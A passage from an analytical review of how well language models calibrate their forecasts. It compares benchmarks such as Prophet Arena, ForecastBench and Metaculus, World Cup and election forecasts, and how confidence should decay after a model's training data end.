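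Yang and colleagues scored forecasts on 1,367 events that settled before 11 October 2025. The table shows some of their results. The ranks are out of 23 entries, a few of which are the same model at different reasoning settings.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Brier rank | ECE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.188 | 0.030 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.188 | 0.036 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 10 | 3 |
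| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.184 | 0.042 | 1 | 4 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 19 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.193 | 0.061 | 8 | 14 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.234 | 0.118 | 22 | 22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 0.165 | 23 | 23 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 | – | – |

The rankings by Brier score and by ECE agree fairly well. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orders, is 0.88 across all 23 models and 0.71 among the 15 with a Brier score below 0.2. Some agreement is automatic because miscalibration raises the Brier score, but being off by four percentage points on every question adds only 0.0016. Most of the agreement seems to arise because stronger models are better at both calibration and discrimination. Market prices are the main exception, since only two entries had a Brier score as good as the market's, yet 18 of the 23 models had a lower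 ECE.

The paper gives no margins of error for ECE. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.03 on 1,367 independent questions, by the estimate in the section on scoring, so this test may be too small to distinguish o3 from perfect calibration. The order of the next few models could easily be due to chance. On a random subset of 100 events, Grok-4's ECE rose to 0.117 and Llama-4-Scout's to 0.153, while GPT-5's fell to 0.020.

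These low errors may not carry over to models that forecast unaided, because the market price was in the prompt. When Yang and colleagues varied the information they gave the models, those with only the prices did nearly as well on average as those with prices and news. Most models' forecasts were close to the market price but less extreme. Among questions that settled as yes, Llama-4-Scout rarely gave probabilities near 100%, even when the market price was that high. The researchers call this conservatism, but their comparison can't show that it was a mistake, because it includes only events that happened, and for those a higher probability always looks better in hindsight. Given the market's higher ECE, moving its prices towards the middle may well have improved calibration.

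Sports made up 76% of the events and politics only 7%. Yang and colleagues also rescored five models on a smaller set with equal shares of sports, entertainment, politics and other subjects. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.179 to 0.128, and the five models ranked in the same order. They reported no ECE for the balanced set, so the results don't show whether the models were as well calibrated on it. The Brier score gives every event equal weight, but the ECE formula gives every question equal weight, so a championship with 30 teams counts 30 times in the ECE, mostly with forecasts near zero.

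The models were better calibrated than the market, but none would have broken even betting against it. Betting a dollar on each question, on whichever side its forecast implied was underpriced, GPT-5 at high reasoning would have got back 94 cents on average. Profit requires identifying which particular prices are wrong, and a model can have a low ECE without being able to do that.

Yang and colleagues also compared ways of asking for a probability on Prophet Arena's live questions. On the 100-event subset, they asked five models for a yes or no ten times and used the share of yes answers as the probability. GPT-5's Brier score worsened from 0.165 to 0.239 and its ECE from 0.020 to 0.071. Asking for the probability of the event and of its opposite, then averaging as described earlier, lowered the ECE of four of the five models by 0.005 to 0.018. Differences that small could be noise on 100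 events.

### ForecastBench and the Brier Index

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. The other half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The halves count equally towards the overall score. A model can answer many dataset questions by looking up how often a series has moved that far before, while market questions more often concern one-off events.

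Superforecasters answered one round of ForecastBench questions, in July 2024, and today's models answer different ones. Raw Brier scores would favour whoever had the easier set, so ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For market questions on the main leaderboard, difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due, so a forecaster who matches that price exactly scores zero. Suppose the market price is 80%, a forecaster predicts 90%, and the event happens. The market's squared error is 0.04 and the forecaster's is 0.01, so the forecaster's adjusted score is −0.03.

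ForecastBench then adds back the average difficulty of all the questions and converts the result into a Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier) × 100

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's code and data, calculates the superforecasters' index as 75.6. Their adjusted score on 57 settled market questions averages −0.0173. Adding the average difficulty of 0.0769 gives 0.0596, whose square root is 0.244. Subtracting that from 1 and multiplying by 100 gives the index. When the index is calculated from unadjusted Brier scores, perfect forecasts score 100 and answering 50% to every question scores 50.

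The index is easier to read than a Brier score, but it also combines calibration and discrimination. The invented model in the section on scoring, with a Brier score of 0.224, has an index of 52.7, which perfect recalibration would raise to 54.4. The index does put an upper bound on ECE, which can't exceed the square root of the Brier score, but the bound is very loose. For example, an unadjusted index of 76 shows only that ECE is at most 0.24.

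Indices from different dates aren't comparable. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old and their adjusted score hadn't changed. The average difficulty that ForecastBench adds back had risen by 37%.

### The claim of parity with superforecasters

*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reported that superforecasters still led the best models by 0.017 in difficulty-adjusted Brier score in January 2026. They extrapolated that models would catch up in November. But in July the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, had already published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

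The institute tested whether each leading system differed in accuracy from the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system (from Cassi AI), 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI submissions, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

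A high p-value doesn't prove equality, because a test with few questions can miss even a large difference. Dominus calculates that the 95% interval for the superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions runs from −0.035 to −0.002. The margin of about 0.017 either way is as large as the gap between humans and models in January. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the intervals overlap substantially and considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also warns that the comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024 and an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time.

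The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. A news search in early December found no results from that round, so the comparison still uses human forecasts from July 2024.

Seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a separate preliminary leaderboard in July, but that leaderboard covers only dataset questions, and early leads on it don't always last. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters in March 2026 and only one still was in mid-April. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in how models compare with them, but this claim is easy to check.

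None of these results measures calibration. According to Bastani and colleagues, Cassi said it makes no final calibration adjustment because current models' forecasts are already broadly well calibrated. The post includes no calibration curve to support this.

### The price-copying objection

ForecastBench's prompts for market questions include the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. Good Judgment objects that a model can score well by repeating that price. It quotes ForecastBench's managers, who found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. GPT-4.5 gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

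Dominus calculated what a pure copier would score on market questions in August 2026 and set it beside the actual results.

| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own model runs, no price in the prompt (median) | 51.5 |
| The same runs with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
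| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

When ForecastBench ran the models without giving them the market price, they did hardly better than answering 50% every time. Adding the price improved their forecasts enormously, but they would still have done better by repeating it unchanged. So for most models, a respectable score on market questions mainly reflects the accuracy of the market price.

Dominus also tested 527 entries individually and concluded that 442 did significantly worse than the price in the prompt and that none demonstrably beat it. As described, however, the test uses adjusted scores, which compare each entry with the price on the due date. That price was ten days newer and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, so the test is too harsh on entries given only the older price. Still, 204 of the 273 published indices are at or below the score an entry would get by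 copying the price in the prompt, which supports the objection for about three quarters of the leaderboard.

The objection is weaker against the top two forecasters, Cassi's system and the superforecasters, which both scored above even the due-date price (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). The p-values aren't corrected for the hundreds of other tests, but other people had singled out both forecasters before Dominus did the calculations. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and at least one wrote that the current figure of 36% seemed about right.

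The Forecasting Research Institute had disclosed the advantage itself, and its scoring adjusts for it by subtracting the market's error, so a forecaster can rank above the market only by being more accurate. This works well for accuracy, but a model that copies market prices also copies the market's calibration. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms, in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened. The calibration curve of a model that copies prices would therefore look good, especially on ForecastBench, where half the market questions have a price within five points of 0 or 100%.

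Cassi's system openly uses the market price. If its forecast differs a lot from the market's, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This review improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01. Using the price is sensible, but users can't assume the system's forecasts will be as reliable on questions without a market.

### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

Metaculus compares a team of its selected professional forecasters with a team of the best bots on the same new questions. This avoids ForecastBench's two-year gap between the human and AI forecasts. The score is a peer score, which is based on the log score. With only two teams, the bots' score on a question is

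100 × ln(p_bots / p_pros),

where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores below. The third column converts each average into how much less probability the bots gave to the actual outcomes.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability relative to professionals | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
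| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower | No |

Professional forecasters clearly beat the bots through mid-2025, but their lead had almost disappeared by 2026. The summer result had a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of about six points either way, so the bots could be slightly better or slightly worse than the professionals. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI systems might pass its professionals by mid-2027.

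On 5 September 2026, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in a different Metaculus contest, the Metaculus Cup, which had hundreds of entrants (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). The two results are compatible, because the Cup ranks individual entrants and finishing first among hundreds takes luck as well as skill. In the summer comparison, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes Cup results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* stated without qualification that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, though "equal" fits the evidence better than "beat".

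A tie with professionals is evidence against extreme overconfidence, because a team that was often 99% sure and wrong would soon fall behind under a log-based score. But a peer score can't separate milder miscalibration from poor discrimination. Forecaster A in the first section was perfectly calibrated but gave the same 30% chance of rain every day. Suppose a rival gave a 3% chance on the 60 drier days, when it rained six times, and an 89% chance on the 40 wetter days, when it rained 24 times. The rival was overconfident by 7 percentage points on the drier days and 29 on the wetter ones, but still beat A by 0.3 points a day because its forecasts distinguished wetter days from drier ones.

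Bots and professionals could therefore have nearly equal scores but very different calibration curves. Testing whether a recalibration formula improves the bots' scores gives more direct evidence of their calibration, and a later section covers this.

### The World Cup and the direction of the error

Most reports describe models as overconfident. Xu and colleagues summarize the research on prediction markets this way and add that models with extended reasoning have a higher expected calibration error (ECE). They cite one study for this, and their description closely matches KalshiBench's conclusions. KalshiBench's ECEs were mostly inflated, but its finding of overconfidence held up.

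Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) found the opposite in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*. They asked four AI assistants about all 104 matches, roughly 24 hours before each kickoff. Each assistant searched the web and gave probabilities for a win by either team or a draw after 90 minutes. The researchers measured ECE on the outcome to which each assistant gave the highest probability. Their Brier score adds the squared errors for all three outcomes, so it isn't comparable with the scores above.

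| Forecaster | Correct picks | ECE | Three-outcome Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.068 | 0.483 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 68.3% | 0.097 | 0.471 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68.3% | 0.111 | 0.473 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.116 | 0.471 |
| Betting market | 68.3% | – | 0.469 |

All four models were underconfident. Their calibration curves lay entirely above the diagonal, so each model's expected calibration error (ECE) equals its share of correct picks minus its average confidence. Claude's picks were right 66.4% of the time, with an average confidence of about 55%. Gemini had the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score.

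Luck could explain some of this. Over 104 matches, a perfectly calibrated forecaster's share of correct picks would typically differ from its average confidence by about five points. A gap as large as Gemini's would occur in about one tournament in seven, and one as large as Claude's in about one in 70. The findings of underconfidence in four assistants are also not independent, because all four made the same pick in 92% of matches. If the favourites happened to win unusually often, every assistant would look underconfident.

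The betting market made the same error. Favourites with a market probability near 48% won 62% of the time, and those near 62% won 78%. Only the heaviest favourites, at around 81%, won about as often as the odds implied. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made $1,041. One tournament can't show whether the market underrated the favourites or they were lucky. The assistants' probabilities for the first-named team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99, so their forecasts shared any error in the odds.

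Underconfidence can lead to losses, as Claude's virtual bets illustrate. Claude mentioned the market in every forecast but bet against the market's favourite 58% of the time, often on draws and underdogs, and lost 18% of its stakes.

Betting odds were also hard to beat in a second World Cup project. Partway through the tournament, both the AI systems and the human participants were behind the betting baseline, with the AI systems closer to it, according to The Scientist's *AI and Humans Duel to Predict World Cup Outcomes* (2026). The project's points system doesn't separate calibration from accuracy.

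### What could explain the difference

Search access alone poorly explains the difference in direction. The World Cup assistants searched and were underconfident. Access to evidence also doesn't guarantee small errors. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model to search and forecast, and its ECE fell to 0.128 when it used collected evidence, lower than that of any leading model in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.5. The leading models' errors were therefore at least twice the typical figure in Prophet Arena, where many of the models were older.

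Access to a market price seems to explain the results better. Prophet Arena's models saw the price and made cautious forecasts relative to it, and the World Cup assistants' forecasts followed the odds almost exactly. But these results come from different models on different questions. Nobody has published calibration curves for the same recent models on the same questions with and without the price.

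The evidence doesn't clearly show whether newer models are better calibrated than older ones. The World Cup assistants are newer than any model in Prophet Arena and had higher ECEs, but they were tested on a single tournament with a different kind of question.

Prophet Arena ran some models at several reasoning settings with identical information, which allows a more direct test of the common claim that longer reasoning inflates confidence. GPT-5's ECE was between 0.036 and 0.044 at three levels of reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was 0.067 with reasoning and 0.073 without. These differences are too small to support the claim. However, DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason, had a far higher ECE than DeepSeek-V3 (0.165 against 0.061), so the training may matter more than the length of the reasoning.

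Calibration depends heavily on the kind of question. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a leading model estimated its chances of solving 87 open conjectures in geometry, with no prediction market to consult. Its estimates averaged 62%, and none was below 50%, but it solved nine of the conjectures (10%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time. Still, its estimates tended to be higher for the conjectures it solved, with an AUROC of 0.71.

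These results give little reason to think that models have become underconfident in general. The best explanation for the World Cup finding is that the models' forecasts relied on existing odds, and favourites won more often than those odds implied. When a model has to produce a probability without a market price, it is safer to assume that it will be overconfident, although the degree of overconfidence varies too much between tests for a single correction to suit every use.

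### Models released since mid-2026

Searches up to early December 2026 found no published calibration curve on news questions for a model known to have been released since mid-2026. The World Cup curves are among the most recent available, but they cover only football. For the reasons given above, the overall scores of newer systems on ForecastBench and Metaculus can't substitute for a calibration curve.

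Some of the data needed to measure calibration are already public. ForecastBench publishes its individual forecasts, and Dominus analysed 423,396 of them on settled market questions. Anyone could use these forecasts to draw a calibration curve for each entry with enough settled questions. The most informative curves would come from the benchmark's paired runs, in which the same model answered the same questions with and without the market price. Comparing the two curves would show how much of a model's calibration comes from the market price.

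## How calibration differs between politics and other subjects

Language models usually get better Brier scores on political questions than on economic ones. Many political questions ask whether a leader will resign, a government will fall or a war will end by some nearby date, and the answer is usually no. A model can score well on these questions by giving them all a low probability, so the better scores don't show that its political probabilities are more trustworthy.

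Suppose a model's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.120 on politics and 0.135 on economics. If 15% of the political events and 35% of the economic ones happened, a forecaster who always gave the base rate would have scored 0.1275 and 0.2275. The model would then be 6% better than the base rate on politics and 41% better on economics, even though its raw score is better on politics.

Election questions are also lopsided because most seats are safe. After the American midterms of November 2026, the prediction market Kalshi announced that its favourites had won 98% of the races called so far, according to UA.News' *Kalshi claims 98% accuracy in US election forecasts*. Ross Dalke of the University of Wisconsin–Madison noted that many races were predictable and that those called early may have been easier. Someone who gives 99% to the right party in 90 safe seats and 50% to each side in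 ten close ones gets a Brier score of 0.025 despite knowing nothing about the close ones. The market price on the same day, or the rule that the party holding a seat keeps it, is a tougher benchmark than the base rate.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* found that telling models to forget past outcomes works much less well on political questions than on business questions. Backtests therefore make models look better than they are, especially on politics.

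### Twelve models and Metaculus's experts

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested twelve models on 334 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament held between July and September 2024, with summaries of recent news on each. Every model answered each question five times, and Lu scored the median answer. OpenAI's o3 had the best Brier score, 0.1352. The last column of the table shows o3's results when Lu asked for its forecast as a story, an experiment described below.

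| Subject | Questions | o3, asked directly | o3, asked for a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics and governance | 112 | 0.1199 | 0.1471 |
| Economics and finance | 82 | 0.1353 | 0.2937 |
| Science and technology | 45 | 0.1486 | 0.2013 |
| Sports | 32 | 0.1649 | 0.1950 |
| Healthcare and biology | 31 | 0.0921 | 0.1305 |
| Arts and recreation | 16 | 0.1740 | 0.1312 |
| Environment and energy | 16 | 0.1893 | 0.2678 |
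| All | 334 | 0.1352 | 0.1985 |

Newer models have since replaced all twelve, so the differences between subjects may have changed.

Eleven of the twelve models in Lu's study did better on politics than on economics. Lu concludes that all of them did, but GPT-4o-mini was an exception. (This count assumes that two rows of o3-pro's results were swapped in print, because they average to its overall scores only if they are swapped back.) The models all answered the same questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than eleven independent results would be. For o3, the gap between politics and economics is 0.015, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.05. Adding a second set of 130 questions from late 2024 widens the gap to 0.031 and narrows the margin to 0.043, so chance could still explain it. Lu gives no base rates by subject, so even a real gap might come from differences between the questions.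 The results for both DeepSeek models also exclude nine questions on relations between China and Taiwan, which DeepSeek's official service blocked.

Lu's comparison of o3 with human experts sets a median against a mean. Lu reports a Brier score of 0.0225 for forecasters paid by Metaculus and 0.1352 for o3, but the experts' score is a median over 157 questions and o3's is a mean over 334. For example, someone who always puts 85% on one side and is right 70% of the time has a median Brier score of 0.0225 and a mean of 0.23. The experts' mean was 0.157, slightly worse than o3's, although on a different mix of questions. The experts may still have been better forecasters, since Wilson reports that Metaculus's professionals were significantly ahead of its bots on shared questions that quarter.

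Lu's calibration curves combine all subjects, so they can't show whether politics differs. Most models were fairly well calibrated on events they gave less than a 10% chance and overconfident about events they forecast as likely. GPT-4.1's curve stayed close to the diagonal up to about 70% and then fell well below it. Qwen3-32B gave some events a probability near 100% when only half of them happened. This asymmetry is another reason to check the base rate. A set of political questions in which few events happen will draw mostly low forecasts, where most of these models did well. The same model could therefore look well calibrated on politics and overconfident on sports even if its calibration at each probability were the same for both.

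For the story version, Lu asked each model to write a scene set the day after the outcome, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the probability they had given, and told it that they are never wrong. Eleven of the twelve models got worse Brier scores this way, and o3's rose to 0.1985. Two Claude models became very underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. Most of o3's decline in accuracy came from economics, where its score more than doubled. On the later set, its economics score hardly changed and its overall score rose only from 0.1375 to 0.1544, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

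### What added news does in different subjects

In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested four models on 150 questions, 25 from each of six subjects. They took the questions from markets and forecasting sites between January and July 2025. The models answered without news, then again with up to ten news snippets published before the question opened. The table shows results for two of the models, first without news and then with it.

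| Subject | GPT-5 accuracy | GPT-5 Brier | GPT-5 ECE | Claude 3.7 accuracy | Claude 3.7 Brier | Claude 3.7 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitics | 84%, 84% | 0.14, 0.13 | 0.09, 0.16 | 84%, 80% | 0.12, 0.15 | 0.12, 0.21 |
| Politics | 64%, 72% | 0.21, 0.18 | 0.17, 0.12 | 68%, 64% | 0.22, 0.26 | 0.25, 0.26 |
| Technology | 68%, 68% | 0.24, 0.23 | 0.23, 0.30 | 68%, 52% | 0.25, 0.29 | 0.27, 0.36 |
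| Entertainment | 52%, 56% | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.20, 0.25 | 68%, 56% | 0.23, 0.27 | 0.18, 0.19 |
| Sports | 52%, 56% | 0.28, 0.23 | 0.26, 0.25 | 48%, 60% | 0.28, 0.22 | 0.33, 0.19 |
| Finance | 56%, 60% | 0.26, 0.23 | 0.20, 0.14 | 44%, 56% | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.31, 0.30 |

The table omits GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 because their probability scores are doubtful. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitical questions without news, yet its Brier score was 0.40. If its numbers were probabilities of "yes" that matched its answers, each right answer would score at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not exceed 0.34. The prompt asked for yes or no and then a "confidence", so this is probably the same mix-up between confidence in the answer and probability of "yes" seen in KalshiBench. Karkar and Chopra's examples include one "no" with a confidence of 0.34 and another with 0.85. The two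 models in the table may have made the same mistake less often.

Accuracy doesn't depend on those numbers. Averaged over all four models without news, it was 85% on geopolitics, 67% on politics and 47% on finance. But three models scored exactly 84% on geopolitics, as they would if about 21 of the 25 events didn't happen and the models answered "no" nearly every time. Karkar and Chopra don't give the base rates. If that guess is right, giving every question a 16% probability would have earned a Brier score of 0.134, about the same as GPT-5 and Claude.

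The subjects can't be ranked by these ECEs, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who spread 25 forecasts evenly over five levels, from 10% to 90%, would have an ECE of about 0.15 by chance.

News helped most in finance and sports and did harm in entertainment and technology. On politics it improved GPT-5's Brier score and worsened Claude's. Karkar and Chopra read the models' explanations and identified three ways in which news misled them:

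- Models treated rumours as fact. Asked whether American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model said no with 0.85 confidence. After reading headlines that such a rise was likely, it switched to yes with 0.65. The tariffs did not reach that level by the deadline.
- News changed what a term seemed to mean. A question asked whether applications to MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. Without news, the model correctly said yes. The news search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model changed its answer to no.
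- Models gave recent events too much weight. One put the chance that the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June at 34%, then raised it to 54% after reading about record highs. The index finished lower.

Karkar and Chopra don't count how often each error occurred. The last example is a weak case of overconfidence, since a forecast of 54% should be wrong nearly half the time. The tariff error is more worrying for political forecasting, because newspapers report proposals and threats far more often than governments carry them out.

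### Opinions and forecasts

A model can prefer one party without overestimating that party's chances. The design studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American races in 2026 and required a single name. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%. The consumer versions of both chatbots initially declined to answer. These recommendations don't show whom either model expected to win.

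A model's forecasts have a political lean when its average probability for one party's candidates differs from the share of them who win. In late October, Attkisson (2026) published a Grok answer in *AI: Big Gains for Democrats in Midterms* that predicted a Democratic Senate, even though Grok mostly recommended Republicans. Grok also predicted that Republicans would win Iowa and Kansas, but Democrats won both. One answer can't establish a lean in either direction, but it shows that a model's recommendations and predictions can differ.

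Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, found a clearer bias in predictions about voters. They took models' daily predictions, made during the 2024 presidential campaign, of what share of voters would view each candidate favourably, and compared them with five polls. All nine model configurations with usable answers overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability, by 10 to 40 points. The errors for Donald Trump were mostly 5 to 10 points and went in both directions. Access to web search didn't remove the bias.

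Parikh and colleagues stress that these are beliefs about the public, which can be wrong without the model favouring anyone. Harris became the candidate only months before the election, so the training data contained much less about her standing as a candidate than about Trump's. Some models also refused to answer, and the rest may be unusually likely to give confident numbers. The study measured favourability, not the probability of winning, so it doesn't show how far the models would have misjudged the election.

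Models can also lean in opposite directions on the same race. Kang (2026), in *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation*, created 5,000 imaginary South Korean voters with ages, regions and political views drawn from census and survey data. A language model then chose a candidate for each voter. In the June 2025 presidential election, the progressive Lee Jae-myung won 49.4% of the vote and the conservative Kim Moon-soo 41.2%. The Chinese model Qwen3 gave Lee 61.3%, 11.8 points too high, and the South Korean model EXAONE gave Kim 58.4%, 17.2 points too high.

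Part of each error arises because the simulations left out a third candidate, who won 8.3% of the vote. Lee won 54.5% of the vote for the top two candidates and Kim won 45.5%. Measured against those shares, the error falls to 6.8 points for Qwen3 and 12.9 for EXAONE. Kang thinks the third candidate's voters came mostly from the centre and right. If all of them had voted for Kim, Qwen3's error would be about 11 points and EXAONE's about 8, and the two models would still err in opposite directions.

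Neither error proves a fixed political bias. Qwen3 overestimated the conservatives by about five points in the parliamentary elections of 2020 and 2024. The prompt matters even more. When the two models were told only to act as a Korean voter, their predicted shares were off by an average of 36.8 points over five elections, compared with 7.1 points with Kang's detailed prompt.

A predicted vote share is also different from a probability of winning. With 5,000 simulated voters, the usual margin of error is about 1.4 points, so someone who took the simulations at face value would conclude from Qwen3 that Lee was certain to win and from EXAONE that Kim was. But that margin covers only random sampling error and leaves out the model's own bias, which was several times larger here.

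### The midterms of November 2026

News searches up to early December 2026 found no language-model probabilities scored against the midterm results, and the available tests are informal. In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots to consult polls and betting markets, and all ten correctly predicted that Democrats would win both chambers. Without the polls, six predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate. The chatbots named winners but gave no probabilities, so their agreement doesn't imply certainty. Markets put the chance of Democrats winning both chambers at about 76%.

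Anyone who stored a model's forecasts before election day can compare their accuracy with that of human forecasters and a prediction market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives Brier scores across 16 races of 0.086 for its superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided. In Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher chance than the market did, and all four Democrats won. Those four races account for about 0.012 of the 0.015 lead. The lead may therefore reflect one correct judgement about the national mood more than skill at forecasting 16 separate races.

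The polls also shared an error, understating the Democratic margin by at least two points in 21 of 27 races for senator and governor, and by about four points on average, according to Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026). Markets missed in the same direction in South Carolina, where they gave the losing Republican a 70% chance (*Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises*, 2026).

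A model that copied the polls would therefore seem to lean Republican in 2026, but it would have seemed to lean Democratic in 2016 and 2020, when polls underestimated Trump. A fair test of partisan lean has to compare the model's probabilities with polls or market prices from the same day, over several elections.

### What a few dozen political questions can establish

Political samples are small. Karkar and Chopra had 25 questions labelled politics, and Lu's experts answered 65. About 7% of the events in Prophet Arena and of the later questions in Resolved Market Forecasting are political, roughly 100 in each. The table shows the 95% margins of error for different sample sizes, based on the spread of o3's scores in Lu's test. The last column assumes that forecasts are spread evenly over five levels from 10% to 90%.

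| Independent questions | Margin on a Brier score | Margin on an observed frequency of 70% | ECE of a perfectly calibrated forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.07 | 18 points | 0.15 |
| 65 | 0.04 | 11 points | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 3 points | 0.02 |

A set of 65 questions can reveal severe overconfidence. For example, if 20 of the forecasts are at 90%, a calibrated forecaster has only about a 4% chance of seeing 15 or fewer of those events happen. Detecting smaller errors takes far more data. A tester needs about 170 forecasts at 70% to have an 80% chance of detecting that those events happen only 60% of the time. Each subject would need about 1,000 questions for o3's gap of 0.015 between politics and economics to reach the edge of the margin of error.

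Election questions provide less information than these figures suggest because their errors are correlated. If the average correlation between errors is ρ, n questions provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, chosen for illustration, 16 Senate races provide about as much information as four independent questions.

National results are even scarcer. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) reports that the final forecasts of a Democratic House ranged from 84% at Decision Desk HQ to 98% at FiftyPlusOne, Morris's own model. The Democrats' victory is consistent with both forecasts. If every House election had a favourite at 84%, the favourites would have to win 18 times in a row before a tester could reject that figure as too low at the 5% significance level. With an election every two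 years, that would take 36 years.

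## Confidence about events after the training data end

The November 2026 midterms make some facts that language models learned in training out of date. A model whose training data stop in mid-2026 will probably still name defeated governors as the current officeholders after their successors are sworn in. By then the question is no longer a forecast, because the answer is public, but the answer isn't in the model's training data. The typical error is to give an outdated answer with the confidence that was justified when it was true.

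### How fast confidence should fall

Suppose a model is 98% sure who holds an office, and offices of that kind change hands at a rate of 20% a year. On the day the training data end, 98% may be exactly right. Eighteen months later, the chance that the same person is still in office is

0.98 × 0.8^1.5 ≈ 0.70.

If 70% of officeholders are still in office when a model is asked about them, a model that still gives its answers 98% confidence is overconfident by 28 points, even though its recall of the training data has not changed. Over many such offices, its Brier score would be about 0.29, worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. Answering 70% would score 0.21.

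The right discount depends on the kind of fact. The table starts from 98% in each case.

| Chance of a change per year | After 6 months | After 18 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 97% | 95% | 92% |
| 20% | 88% | 70% | 50% |
| 50% | 69% | 35% | 12% |

The formula assumes that a change is equally likely at any time. That is a fair approximation for football coaches, who can lose their jobs in any month, but a poor one for offices with fixed terms. A governor who can't run again will almost certainly stay in office until the successor's inauguration and leave then. When the electoral calendar is available, a model should use it. Either way, the estimate depends on today's date, which the training data can't supply.

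*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2021) called this property temporal calibration. It gave the example of Alaska, where the capital will probably be the same in twenty years but the governor is nearly impossible to predict that far ahead. The researchers trained models on an equal number of news articles from each year between 2010 and 2018, adding the year before the text in one version, and then asked about later years. The models' uncertainty rose fastest for facts the researchers had picked as likely to change often. This evidence was qualitative, based on hand-written queries, and doesn't show whether uncertainty rose by the right amount.

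### The fact-duration method of 2023

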